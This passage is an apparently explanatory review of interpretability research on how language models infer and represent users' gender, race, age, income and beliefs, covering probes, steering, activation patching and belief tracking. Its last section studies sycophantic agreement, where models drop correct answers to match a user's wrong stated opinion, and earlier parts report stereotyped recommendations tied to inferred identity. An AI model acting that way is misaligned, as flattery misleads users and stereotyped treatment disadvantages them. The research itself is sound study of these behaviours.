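As a control, the researchers tried to rebuild v₁₂ using v₁ and v₂ from a different conversation that hinted at the same two traits. The error rose from about 35% of the length of v₁₂ to about 90%. If the vectors mainly represented "Black user" and "female user", another conversation with a Black woman should have produced nearly the same ones. Most of their content must therefore be specific to each conversation, such as which festival or hobby the user mentioned. The smaller part shared by users with the same trait is the better candidate for a representation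 of that trait.

The cues' effects on the recommendations were less additive than their effects on the activations. The recommendations changed by 28 to 38% less than the sum of the changes that each trait's cues caused alone. Some of this shortfall has mundane explanations. Each list has only five films, which limits how much it can change. Almost any rewording of a conversation also alters the list a little, and adding two distances counts this background variation twice. Yan and colleagues point out that the internal and external measures are not in comparable units, so the experiment cannot show where in the process the shortfall arises.

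A few results suggested that traits interact. When Llama received cues that the user was Black instead of White, the share of films associated with a race rose by 26 percentage points for users who seemed to be women and by 10 points for users who seemed to be men. But only 12 of 405 such comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and two of the five models had none.

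### Taking a trait out

If a direction carries a trait's influence on the answers, deleting it should remove that influence. Yan and colleagues averaged the changes that one trait's cues caused across conversations, which leaves mostly the part they have in common. They subtracted any overlap with the other trait's direction and scaled the result to a vector v of length one. While the model wrote its recommendations, they replaced x with

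x′ = x − α(v·x)v

With α = 1, this deletes the component of x along v. With α = 5, it reverses that component and makes it four times as large.

The experiment targeted both traits in each of three pairs, on three models, for a total of 18 tests. The share of films associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in seven tests. In three of those seven, films associated with the other trait stayed about as common as before. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for those three cases and, for contrast, one from Qwen3-8B.

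| Model and pair of traits | Removed | α | Targeted trait | Other trait | Targeted trait at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | 5 | −16.9 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Gender | 5 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | 2 | −3.0 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | 4 | −13.0 | −10.4 | −5.9 |

The researchers chose the α for each test that reduced the targeted trait most, which inflates the results. At α = 1, where the edit only deletes, none of the three selective reductions is statistically significant. Mistral's 16.9-point reduction comes almost entirely from pushing the component past zero, so it is evidence that the direction can influence the films but only weak evidence that it normally does. Qwen's reduction persists at α = 1. A random edit of the same size did not reproduce it, and scores on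 a general knowledge test fell by no more than 0.6 points. But films associated with age declined along with those associated with race, so the direction seems to represent something broader than race.

Instructing a model to ignore the trait is a simpler remedy than editing its user representation. The instruction was less effective than the edit for race cues in Qwen but more effective for gender cues in Llama, where it cut the associated films by 7.6 points and the edit increased them by 1.4.

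Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate a representation of race from the topics associated with it, and they do not claim that the models infer anyone's identity. If a user has mentioned Kwanzaa, a model may be more likely to recommend *Black Panther* because the two often appear in similar texts. It could make that connection without representing the user as Black.

### A belief about the user, or a push towards certain words

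Steering results are ambiguous in the same way. If steering a model towards "female" makes it recommend a dress, the model may now represent the user as a woman, or the steering may have made the word "dress" more likely in any answer about clothes, no matter who will wear them.

Asking about another person's clothes would help to show whether steering changes the model's representation of the user or just makes feminine words more likely. If the user asks what her brother should wear to a wedding, a change in the user representation should leave the answer as a suit, while a general push towards feminine words should affect his outfit too. "Which changing room should I stay out of?" would be a better test, because the two explanations predict opposite answers. A model that represents the user as a woman should answer "the men's", but a push towards feminine words would favour "the women's".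 No published study appears to have asked a model such questions while steering its representation of a user trait.

The closest experiment used prompts. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, gave nine language models a sentence such as "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. In another version, the person only walked past the store. Across 124 things with a stereotyped gender, having one in the scene shifted answers towards the stereotype 73% as much as having the person engage with it. When the scene contained only things associated with women, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a control sentence about walking down the street. In four models without chat training, the researchers also measured the probabilities of "she" and "he" directly, and presence alone produced 81% of the shift that engagement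 did.

The same effect appeared with concepts unrelated to gender. When the prompt said that Henry likes koalas, the models tended to name a favourite food for Michael that was closer in meaning to koalas than the food they named when the prompt didn't mention Henry. In four of the nine models, this happened more often with two different people than with one. Evidently, an association with one person can affect an answer about another. If a word in the prompt can have this effect, a steering vector might too.

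These results are hard to reconcile with the car-brand test of Viégas and Wattenberg, in which it mattered who owned the Rolls-Royce. The prompts may explain some of the conflict. A sentence about "someone" who walks past a shop gives the model no other information about that person, so even a weak association can change the answer, and none of these people is the chatbot's user. Engaging with the thing also had some effect, since the shift was smaller without it. Still, anyone who interprets a steering result as a change of belief about the user now has to rule out a well-documented alternative.

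Steering along a direction that detects something about users can also change the model's own writing style. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.2-3B to detect wording that is more common among women, such as hedges and expressions of uncertainty. Steering along the probe's direction in the fifth layer made the model hedge more. The paper treats this as confirmation that the probe had captured something the model uses, which seems fair, but the probe may have captured a representation of hedged writing, whoever the writer is. A judge who compared the steered replies might well conclude that the model was now addressing a woman.

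Some tests of steering can mislead in a cruder way. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering directions from multiple-choice questions about behaviour in a given setting, where A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters. A direction towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it carries that meaning, but should still favour C if it has picked up the answer format.

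Under all five new letter assignments, the effect of steering followed the old letter more than the meaning. With the original letters, steering widened the target's lead over its rival by 4.63 in log probability. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the old letter's lead still grew by 3.00, while the intended meaning's lead shrank by 0.33. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect. But on a different dataset, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, steering followed the meaning more than the letter. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same kind of steering can support different conclusions.

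They did not study user traits. Their result applies most directly to experiments that score steering by multiple choice, as Holmov and colleagues did for their flip rates, although shuffling the options guards against a preference for one letter. Chen and colleagues collected open-ended answers, which have no option letters. The method of keeping the direction fixed while changing which words would express the belief also applies to user traits, as in the changing-room question.

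A few results suggest that the edit changes a model of the user rather than just making certain words more likely. Prices rise, and a higher number is not obviously a "rich" word in the way that "dress" is a feminine one. The direct flight to Hawaii also fits a user model, though texts about expensive travel probably mention direct flights more often. Neither result shows that the model attributes the wealth to the user. An easy test would be to ask it what a poorer friend should buy.

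### Inferences that do not reach the answer

An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter. The stories for sons used 8.5% more words about agency and 6.7% fewer about warmth and community. In Llama-3.2-3B, the child's gender was easy to read from the activations at the end of the prompt. Yet swapping those activations between matched requests for sons and daughters changed the word counts no more than a random edit of the same size did. This held for all 12 comparisons, at three layers.

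The swap leaves "daughter" in the request untouched, so the model can still attend to it while writing each word of a story. The gender at the end of the prompt may be a redundant copy of information that the model gets elsewhere. Testing that would require changing the activations at "daughter" and at every later token. The child is not the user, but a null result for a user's gender would raise the same problem.

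In other cases, nothing in the model's answers suggests that it uses what it has inferred. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave the open-weight model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically White names, and its decisions differed within only 22 pairs. But inside the network, the length of the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

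The researchers then added this average difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with White names. At the highest strength, doing this in some middle layers turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Subtracting the difference for applicants with Black names had much less effect. Adding differences between names from the same racial group also changed fewer decisions, so an arbitrary change of name would probably not have had the same effect.

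This is good evidence that the direction can affect a decision. It is weaker evidence that the model suppresses a hidden bias, because the average difference that the names produced was about 1% of the size of the activations, and the strongest push was 40 times that difference. Tripathy and Buckmann also took the difference from a late layer and added it to a middle one, where 10 times the difference was enough to reverse every approval. They conclude that the late difference still carries information relevant to the decision. However, it was also a much longer vector, which could account for some of its greater effect. The results varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, decisions changed most for applicants with Black names, and steering Llama-3.1-8B did not reliably reverse decisions.

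An informal study posted on a forum in August 2026 looked for the same separation in much more capable models, using conversations alone. The author invented two users, one who talked about Aspen and boarding school and one who talked about working double shifts and struggling to heat an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary, and the author asked the model to estimate each user's income only after it had answered. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated roughly $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, around a tenfold difference, but its salary advice to them, $147,500 and $145,000, differed by about 2%. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, while GPT-5.6 declined to name a figure but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as cues.

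The study compares only one pair of invented users on one question, and it does not report the number of repetitions. The model was also asked about income last, so it may have formed its estimate only after giving the advice. And a fair salary depends mainly on the job, so a sensible adviser who knew exactly how rich each user was would still recommend nearly the same figure to both.

The author also found that the models recommended more romance when the user asked for a book warmly, with emojis, and more science fiction and thrillers when the user was blunt. The author guesses that later training left the models' social associations in place but limited when they can influence an answer, so they affect matters of taste but not decisions where using them would look like discrimination. The results fit that guess, but a warm message with emojis also hints at what someone likes to read, whatever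 their gender.

The same author reported that steering small open-weight models towards higher socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 2%, because it came from steering the model rather than from details a user mentioned. A fairer comparison would use one open-weight model for both and add a question to which income is relevant, such as how much rent the user can afford. If the cues about Aspen and double shifts changed the advice on rent but not on salary, and patching traced the change in rent advice to a representation of the user's income, the model would be selectively using what it had inferred.

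## How the picture of the user forms and changes during a conversation

In ordinary use, a chatbot's picture of its user can change only through the text of the conversation, because nobody is steering the model's activations. If that picture is a concept of a person, it should depend on many kinds of evidence, last from one message to the next, and change when the user corrects it.

### What one word or emoji does

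*What gives you away*, a forum post from August 2026, measured how small edits to a message change the outputs of probes for the user's traits. The author made 520 pairs of messages from 48 neutral ones on subjects such as travel and cooking. The messages in each pair differed in one feature, such as an emoji, slang, punctuation or a word about price. The author ran both versions through Llama-3.2-3B, a small chatbot, and compared the outputs of probes modelled on those that Chen and colleagues built in 2024.

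Adding a luxury word such as "five-star" changed the estimated social class in 6 of 10 pairs, while adding a budget word such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. A change of category also depends on how close the original message was to the border between categories, so these counts don't show that luxury words carry more weight. Adding an emoji changed the gender estimate in 15% of messages, always from male to female, but the probe classified most neutral messages as coming from men, so fewer could change in the other direction.

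The size of a movement is easier to interpret in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the user is male. A neutral message scored 0.94, or 2.75 in log odds. "As a dad of three" raised this to 5.5, and "as a mum of three" lowered it to 0, which is even odds. The figures fit a running total in which each cue adds or subtracts its own amount:

L = L₀ + w₁ + w₂ + …

Adding up cues can be a reasonable way to form a belief. Bayes' rule does the same with independent pieces of evidence, where each w is the logarithm of how many times likelier the cue is to come from a man than from a woman. But the amounts here look wrong. Hardly any men call themselves a mum of three, so the phrase should be almost conclusive evidence that the user is a woman. Yet a single emoji, in a message about staying calm on a turbulent flight, moved the probe further than that phrase did, by about 4.2,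 from 0.88 male to 0.90 female. This was an extreme case, since emojis moved the gender probe by only 0.62 on average.

The probe also confused the user's gender with that of their relatives. It rated "My husband and I" as more male than "My wife and I", although it rated "I have a husband" as female. In the comments, the author adds that mentioning a brother or sister also tends to shift the user's estimated gender. The author doubts that larger models would make this mistake.

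Three other chatbots, with up to 9 billion parameters, showed much the same pattern of sensitivities, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But the author trained all the probes on the same kind of role-played conversations, so the probes may reflect the role-players' stereotypes. One commenter suggested that the male default came from the probe, not the model. The author replied that the model itself answered "male" 78% of the time when asked after a neutral message, so the probe probably didn't create the default, though it may have exaggerated it.

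### Different cues to the same group

If a model combines names, statements and past chats into one picture of the user, different cues to the same group should affect its answers in similar ways. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested this on seven models with 1,666 requests for advice, judgements or writing. The users belonged to ten groups defined by age, gender or race. The researchers signalled the group through a name or an explicit statement, in either the system prompt (the operator's instructions) or the user's message. In other cases, they supplied an earlier conversation, written by a real member of the group or by a language model playing one.

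The models' answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 combinations of a task and a trait when the user stated the trait explicitly. They differed in 9 combinations when the cue was a real earlier conversation, and in only 1 when it was a name in the system prompt. Which groups the models treated differently also depended on the cue. Of the nine combinations where real conversations made a difference, only two showed the same differences with any other cue. Older users received salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

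The answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, but much of this correlation probably comes from the questions themselves. A symptom that warrants a visit to the doctor under one cue will usually warrant one under another.

Models seem to connect a user's name with explicit descriptions such as "I am a woman", at least well enough for the same probe to work on both. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that probes trained on users who stated their gender or race also worked when the only cue was a name or an occupation, and that the probes' predictions from names agreed with census data. This is evidence against an inference by Weeber and colleagues, who did not examine any activations, that models do not connect a user's name or past conversation to their internal representations of explicit descriptions.

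Weeber and colleagues suggest that statements affect the answers so much more because a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to take the trait into account. Someone who announces their age before asking about salaries presumably thinks it matters. A model could therefore represent the trait the same way in both cases but use it only when the user has made it seem relevant.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) measured how far each demographic cue shifted the answers of three models, including GPT-5.2, from those they gave without a cue. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. When the group was the same but the type of cue differed, the correlation was only about 0.66, and it fell to 0.49 between African American dialect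 and the other cues.

Part of this contrast comes from the form of the prompts. Putting a name or an old conversation before a question changes the prompt in ways unrelated to race, for both groups. Neplenbroek and colleagues likewise found that salary recommendations differed more between prompts with and without an earlier conversation than between demographic groups. Comparing Black and White users who gave the same type of cue removes this problem. The cues still had conflicting effects in this comparison. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some cues made a favourable answer more likely for Black users and others made it less likely. This is hard to reconcile with a single belief about race that every cue influences, though dialect and past conversations also differ in tone and subject.

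### Six rounds after an introduction

To study persistence, *Reading Between the Prompts* used 14,000 conversations built from templates. A simulated user says hello, with or without stating a trait ("Hello, I am a 16-year-old"). In each of six more rounds, the user asks for advice about a food, drink, hobby or character trait. Some items are neutral, such as bread, and others are stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users. The conversations covered 13 groups and ran on three open-weight chatbots: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

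The researchers took measurements after the introduction and again after one, three and six more rounds. Each time they temporarily added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". They applied their probes, which have a "no information" option, and computed the surprisal of every possible answer:

surprisal = −log P(answer)

The most likely answer has the lowest surprisal. The researchers also asked the chatbot about the user directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about the user's favourite hobby.

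When users stated a trait and then discussed neutral subjects, most of the information lasted. After six rounds, Llama's probes were still right at least 91% of the time for every trait, and Gemma's at least 87%. The accuracy of OLMo's gender probe fell from 100% to 44%, but the right gender still had the lowest surprisal in 90% of OLMo's conversations, so the model had evidently not lost the information. In Gemma, the gender probe was right 94% of the time, while the right gender had the lowest surprisal in 69% of conversations.

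OLMo's result probably arose because the researchers trained the probes only on introductions. The model may encode gender differently as the conversation grows, and a fixed probe would then miss it. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind for factual claims. The researchers trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot comes to describe itself as conscious. The probe still sorted answers about basic science correctly, but it reversed on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", even though a different model had produced the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not test user traits, but their result means that a change in a probe's reading could reflect a change in how the model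 encodes a trait as well as a change in what it believes about the user.

The chatbots' direct answers about their users lost accuracy faster than the probes did. Right after the introduction, Gemma named the user's income level correctly in 61% of direct answers. Six rounds later, none of its answers named it correctly, although its probe was right 99.8% of the time. Most such failures were refusals or answers that mentioned no group.

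### When hobbies contradict a stated identity

When users had stated nothing about themselves, stereotyped items could have a large effect. Gemma's probe output "Asian" in 99% of conversations about items associated with Asian people, compared with 7% of neutral conversations. For Llama the figures were 25% and zero, and for OLMo both were zero. The chatbots almost never named a race when asked directly, but when Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", it described Korean street food and K-pop.

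Some of this inference is reasonable, since the researchers took their items from studies of stereotypes and of groups' actual preferences, and six hints in the same direction are some evidence. More oddly, the probes for Gemma and Llama output "child" in at least 90% of conversations that contain no hint about age, perhaps because sentences like "I often eat bread, it's my favorite food" sound childish.

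A user's stated identity should count for more than indirect evidence, such as a taste for miso soup. The researchers tested this with users who stated one identity and then discussed items associated with another. The table gives the probes' outputs after six rounds for a few combinations.

| Model | Stated identity | Items associated with | Stated identity, neutral items | Stated identity, conflicting items | Stereotyped identity, conflicting items |
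|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | White | Asian people | 100% | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 100% | 24% | 74% |
| Gemma | Black | White people | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Gemma | Non-binary | Men | 85% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama | Black | Hispanic people | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Llama | Female | Men | 91% | 55% | 39% |
| OLMo | Male | Women | 81% | 42% | 0% |

Gemma's probe did worst on White and non-binary users, for whom it favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one in every combination tested. Llama's probe identified stated race much more reliably, except for White users, but often got gender wrong. OLMo's probe mostly seems to have stopped detecting the stated gender without detecting the stereotyped one instead. It did worst on women, whom it identified correctly 9% of the time after neutral conversations and 2% of the time after conversations about items associated with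 men.

Items associated with White people hardly changed how Gemma represented Black or Asian users. If the model treats White as the default for American users, it may have learned that such items provide little information about any user.

The answers changed less than the probes' predictions. In the table's first row, Gemma's probe classified White users as Asian 68% of the time, but only 2% of the answers to indirect questions mentioned Asian identity alone. The answers changed more for gender, where conflicting items raised the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only the wrong gender by 8 to 20 percentage points.

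The share of Gemma's indirect answers that recognised non-binary users as non-binary also fell, from 57% to about 30%. Llama scored zero on the direct question for these users even without conflicting items. This was partly an artefact, because Llama tended to explain that non-binary means neither female nor male, which the scoring program counted as naming several genders.

### Correcting the picture by steering

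The researchers then tried to restore the stated identity by steering the model along the probe's direction for that identity. For men who had discussed items associated with women, this raised the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only the right gender from 46% to 81%. After steering, the stated group also had the lowest surprisal in most conversations. The paper's summary gives this share as above 77% in all cases, but its detailed results go as low as 53%, for non-binary users in Llama.

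This result is weaker than it seems, because surprisal measures how likely the model is to name the trait at the same point the probe's direction came from. When the researchers pushed Gemma hardest towards "male", a story about the user's hobby broke down into repetitions of "son", a word men had used to introduce themselves in the training data. So the direction contains at least some preference for particular words. The researchers also had to supply the right identity, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can correct itself.

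Steering towards "no information" did not remove stereotyped guesses about users who had stated nothing about themselves. In Llama, the share of indirect answers that mentioned Hispanic identity after Hispanic-associated items rose from 34% to 42%. The examples of "no information" were all plain greetings, such as "Hello, how are you?", so the steering direction may represent that kind of opening more than a lack of information about the user.

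### When someone else takes over the keyboard

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a 2025 forum post, describes a harder test of revision on Llama-3.2-3B, in which a different user takes over partway through the conversation. The post uses probes for four age groups, trained on 600 of the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues released, again with a sentence about the user's age added at the end. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote 96 conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In half of them, the users announce the change. For example, a child asking about dinosaurs says it's bedtime, and his mother takes over to ask for educational activities. In the other half, the change is unannounced, as when a child asks for a story about a flying brontosaurus and the next message requests a memo about project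 deadlines.

The probe switched to the new age group almost at once after an announcement. Without an announcement, the switch took an average of zero to two turns, depending on the new group.

A commenter on the post objected that the probe's success might come from "leakage from the elicitation prompt and topic". The added sentence may lead the model to infer the user's age, as with the earlier reading probes. If the probe has learned to detect topics, its prediction will also switch when the conversation moves from dinosaurs to deadlines, whether or not the model represents a new person. It is plausible that the probe learned topics, since Garg's word counter predicted age as well as the published probes did on conversations from the same source. The mother's message is a somewhat better test because it is still about dinosaurs, but it contains the word "mother" and an adult's vocabulary.

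The probe seems to have been blending messages. When the user switched from a child to an adult without announcement, it still output "adolescent" after the adult's second message, although no adolescent had taken part. The author also found that the activations for different ages lie along a smooth curve from youngest to oldest, so averaging a child's messages with an adult's could give an age in between. Blending may also explain why switches to adolescents registered immediately in every conversation. If the model had represented the adult as a new user, the probe should have moved from "child" to "adult" without passing through "adolescent", though this evidence comes from a single conversation.

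### One picture or a running total

For the small models in these experiments, a running total of cues explains most of the results. It explains why mentioning a husband can make a user seem more male, why a few hobbies can outweigh a stated race in Gemma's probe, and why cues for a child and an adult can together make a user seem adolescent. The total must include older cues, because the effect of a single statement in the introduction often lasted through six rounds on other subjects. Statements must carry a large weight that fades slowly, and this weight seems to be larger in Llama than in Gemma.

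Models may generally have more trouble updating their picture of what a user wants than maintaining it. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested whether models keep up when users change their requests. Further changes to the request lowered accuracy, but repeating a turn without changing the request did not. Fewer than 50 training steps raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 64% to 76%, so at least some of the weakness is easy to fix with training.

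None of these experiments includes the kind of correction that would separate the two accounts. Announcing a new user adds fresh cues about that user, so a running total would move in the right direction too. A better correction would withdraw old evidence without adding any. Suppose a user's first three messages mention arthritis, a pension and grandchildren. The fourth message then has two versions:

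- "My neighbour wrote those messages, not me."
- "I wrote those messages, not my neighbour."

The two versions use almost the same words, so a running total should be nearly the same for both. If the model can revise its picture of the user, that picture should return to its starting point after "My neighbour wrote those messages" and remain that of an elderly person after the other version. The researcher would then ask the model to suggest a film, a holiday and an exercise plan, and check whether all three answers changed together. Adding several neutral messages before those requests would show whether the correction lasts.

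## What the user knows and believes

Unlike age and gender, a user's beliefs often concern subjects the chatbot has its own information about, and the two can conflict. Suppose a user writes that their flight leaves at six, while a search result in the transcript gives the new time as four. To help, the chatbot has to keep track of both times and which one the user believes. Researchers have mostly studied this ability using characters in short stories, because they can control what each character sees.

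### Noor and the oat milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses a story about a barista called Noor, who fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Each version ends with a statement about the pitcher, and the researchers labeled each statement by whether it was true and whether Noor would believe it.

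| Version | Statement | True? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Psychologists call the version in which Noor doesn't see the swap a false-belief task. Someone who can't separate her belief from the facts will say she thinks the pitcher contains almond milk.

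An attention block has many *heads*, each of which fetches its own information from earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the output of every head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot, at the last token of the statement. The probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most could not predict what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with over 80% accuracy.

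Adding up a separate weight for each word could not predict Noor's belief, because each statement and each version of the story has one "yes" and one "no" in the table's last column. The network must have combined what happened to the milk with what Noor saw. But it could have got every row right without representing Noor at all, by working out whether the statement was true and reversing the answer if the story contained "does not see". Zhu and colleagues also found that the words that most affected the heads' outputs along the probes' directions included those describing the character's original aims and actions, as well as the swap and whether the character saw it. That is more of the story than this crude rule needs, though a word's influence doesn't reveal what the network did with it.

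The researchers then steered the heads towards "the character believes this, and it is false". Without steering, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33% when the character had missed it. Guessing between the two options would have scored about 50%, so the model tended to answer with what was true, whatever the character knew. Steering raised accuracy to 66% when the character had missed the change, and lowered it to 85% when the character had seen it. The share of stories for which Mistral got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%.

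The same edit worked less well on another small model, DeepSeek-7B. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, and the share of stories where the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. This is roughly what would happen if steering just made the model favour the outdated answer, regardless of what the character saw.

Also in 2024, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues examined how prompt wording and fine-tuning affect such representations in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. By then, researchers could use probes to find something like a character's belief and could improve a model's answers by editing its activations, but neither method showed how the model arrives at the belief.

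### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole computation that tracks characters' beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two people work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see the other, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee and doesn't know what is in the bottle.

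Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second object, and coffee is the second drink. Prakash and colleagues call these labels *ordering IDs* and found those for characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup beside the drink's own ID. This information is in place by layers 33 to 38.
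3. When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the final token. Attention matches them to the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the drink's ID.
4. The final token now holds "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this ID to fetch the word itself, "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each fetching operation a *lookback*. It works like a library catalogue. One copy of an ID, the address, sits beside the information to be fetched. Another copy, the pointer, sits where the model will need that information. Attention turns the pointer p into a query and the address a into a key,

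q = W_Q p  and  k = W_K a

and attends more strongly to a token the larger q·k is. Training has shaped the two weight matrices so that copies of the same ID match.

The best evidence for this account comes from an activation patching experiment. The researchers ran the model on the original story, where the answer was "coffee", and on another story in which the characters and objects came in the opposite order and the drinks were new. There the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the final token from the second run into the first. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested, but copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model consistently answer "beer".

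Beer was not the right answer to either question. If the copied vector had contained a drink, it would have been tea. The vector must instead have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

The model uses another lookback to track what the characters can see. If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, she should also know that the bottle contains beer. Changing the activations at that sentence altered the answer only up to layer 23, and changing them at the question altered it only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to change both to alter the answer, as one would expect if the model was matching a pointer in one place with an address in the other. The lookback seems to fetch the ID of the person observed, though stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

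These experiments pass the intervention test more convincingly than steering does, because the model gave the specific wrong answer that the researchers had predicted. The experiments used rigid templates and only stories the model had already answered questions about correctly, but Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in the collection of stories that includes Noor's. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) likewise attributes the difference between belief and reality to how a model routes information, rather than to storing the two separately.

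### From Carla to the user

A model could use much of this mechanism to track the beliefs of a chatbot's user as well as a character's. The role markers identify the user's messages, so the model could attach a "user" ID to what those messages assert, much as it attaches Carla's ID to the coffee, and look the assertions up later. The mechanism would also fit the possibility that a chatbot carries evidence about its user from message to message and forms a belief only when a request calls for one. Llama stores who did what as it reads the story, and can wait until the question arrives to work out that Carla believes the cup contains coffee.

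However, an ordering ID only links Carla to her cup and carries no other information about her. A model could keep perfect track of which statements came from its user without inferring anything about what kind of person the user is.

The traveller with the changed flight also presents difficulties that Carla doesn't. The stories describe who can observe whom, but a transcript rarely includes what the user has seen. Users often can't see a chatbot's search results, and the model would have to know that. The user asks when to leave for the airport, and nobody asks the chatbot what the user believes. A good answer uses the new time and warns the user about the change, and the warning is appropriate only because the user believes the flight still leaves at the old time. None of these experiments tests whether a model's representation of a user's false belief leads to such a warning.

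### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

Research on users' own beliefs has concentrated on *sycophantic agreement*, in which a model gives up a correct answer to match one the user has stated. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the dashboard, traced this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They took multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering from a standard benchmark and wrote three versions of each. Take a question whose correct answer is (D), helium:

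- The *plain* prompt contains the question and its four options. The model answers (D).
- The *deceptive* prompt adds the user's opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)", where (B) is hydrogen. The model answers (B).
- The *label-swapped* prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the letters of helium and hydrogen. The model answers (B), which is now correct.

The last two prompts both change the model's answer from (D) to (B), but only one uses an opinion to do it, so comparing them separates how the model processes the opinion from how it ordinarily chooses a letter. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion, however the answer letters were swapped, and answered incorrectly when the user gave a wrong opinion. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong opinion changed the answer to about a third of the questions it could otherwise answer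 correctly.

They then copied the vector at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. Let Δ be the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new one. The measure of how far the patch restores the original answer is

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

where "changed" refers to the deceptive or label-swapped run before patching. R is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the original answer completely.

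With the label-swapped prompt, R stayed near zero until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer, and then rose sharply. With the deceptive prompt, R began to rise around layer 12. So the opinion reached the last token several layers before the model had retrieved any answer, and then biased the retrieval.

A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried most of this effect. On deceptive prompts, their outputs revealed the answer the user favoured but not the correct one. The researchers selected only cases where the model had given a sycophantic answer, then replaced the outputs of the four most influential heads with those from the plain run. This lowered the share of sycophantic answers in Llama from 100% to 13.5%. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B spread the opinion over more heads, and replacing ten lowered their shares to 18.6% and 23%.

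Patching removes only what the opinion added to a head's output. The researchers also tried switching heads off, which removes their entire output. In Llama, switching off a single head raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6. Switching off a small set of heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy.

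Mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion when the researchers changed its form. Eight of the top ten were the same in each of three variations: trivia questions without lettered options, opinions given after the model had already answered, and answers the user described without naming, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. The heads therefore don't just copy a letter or a word.

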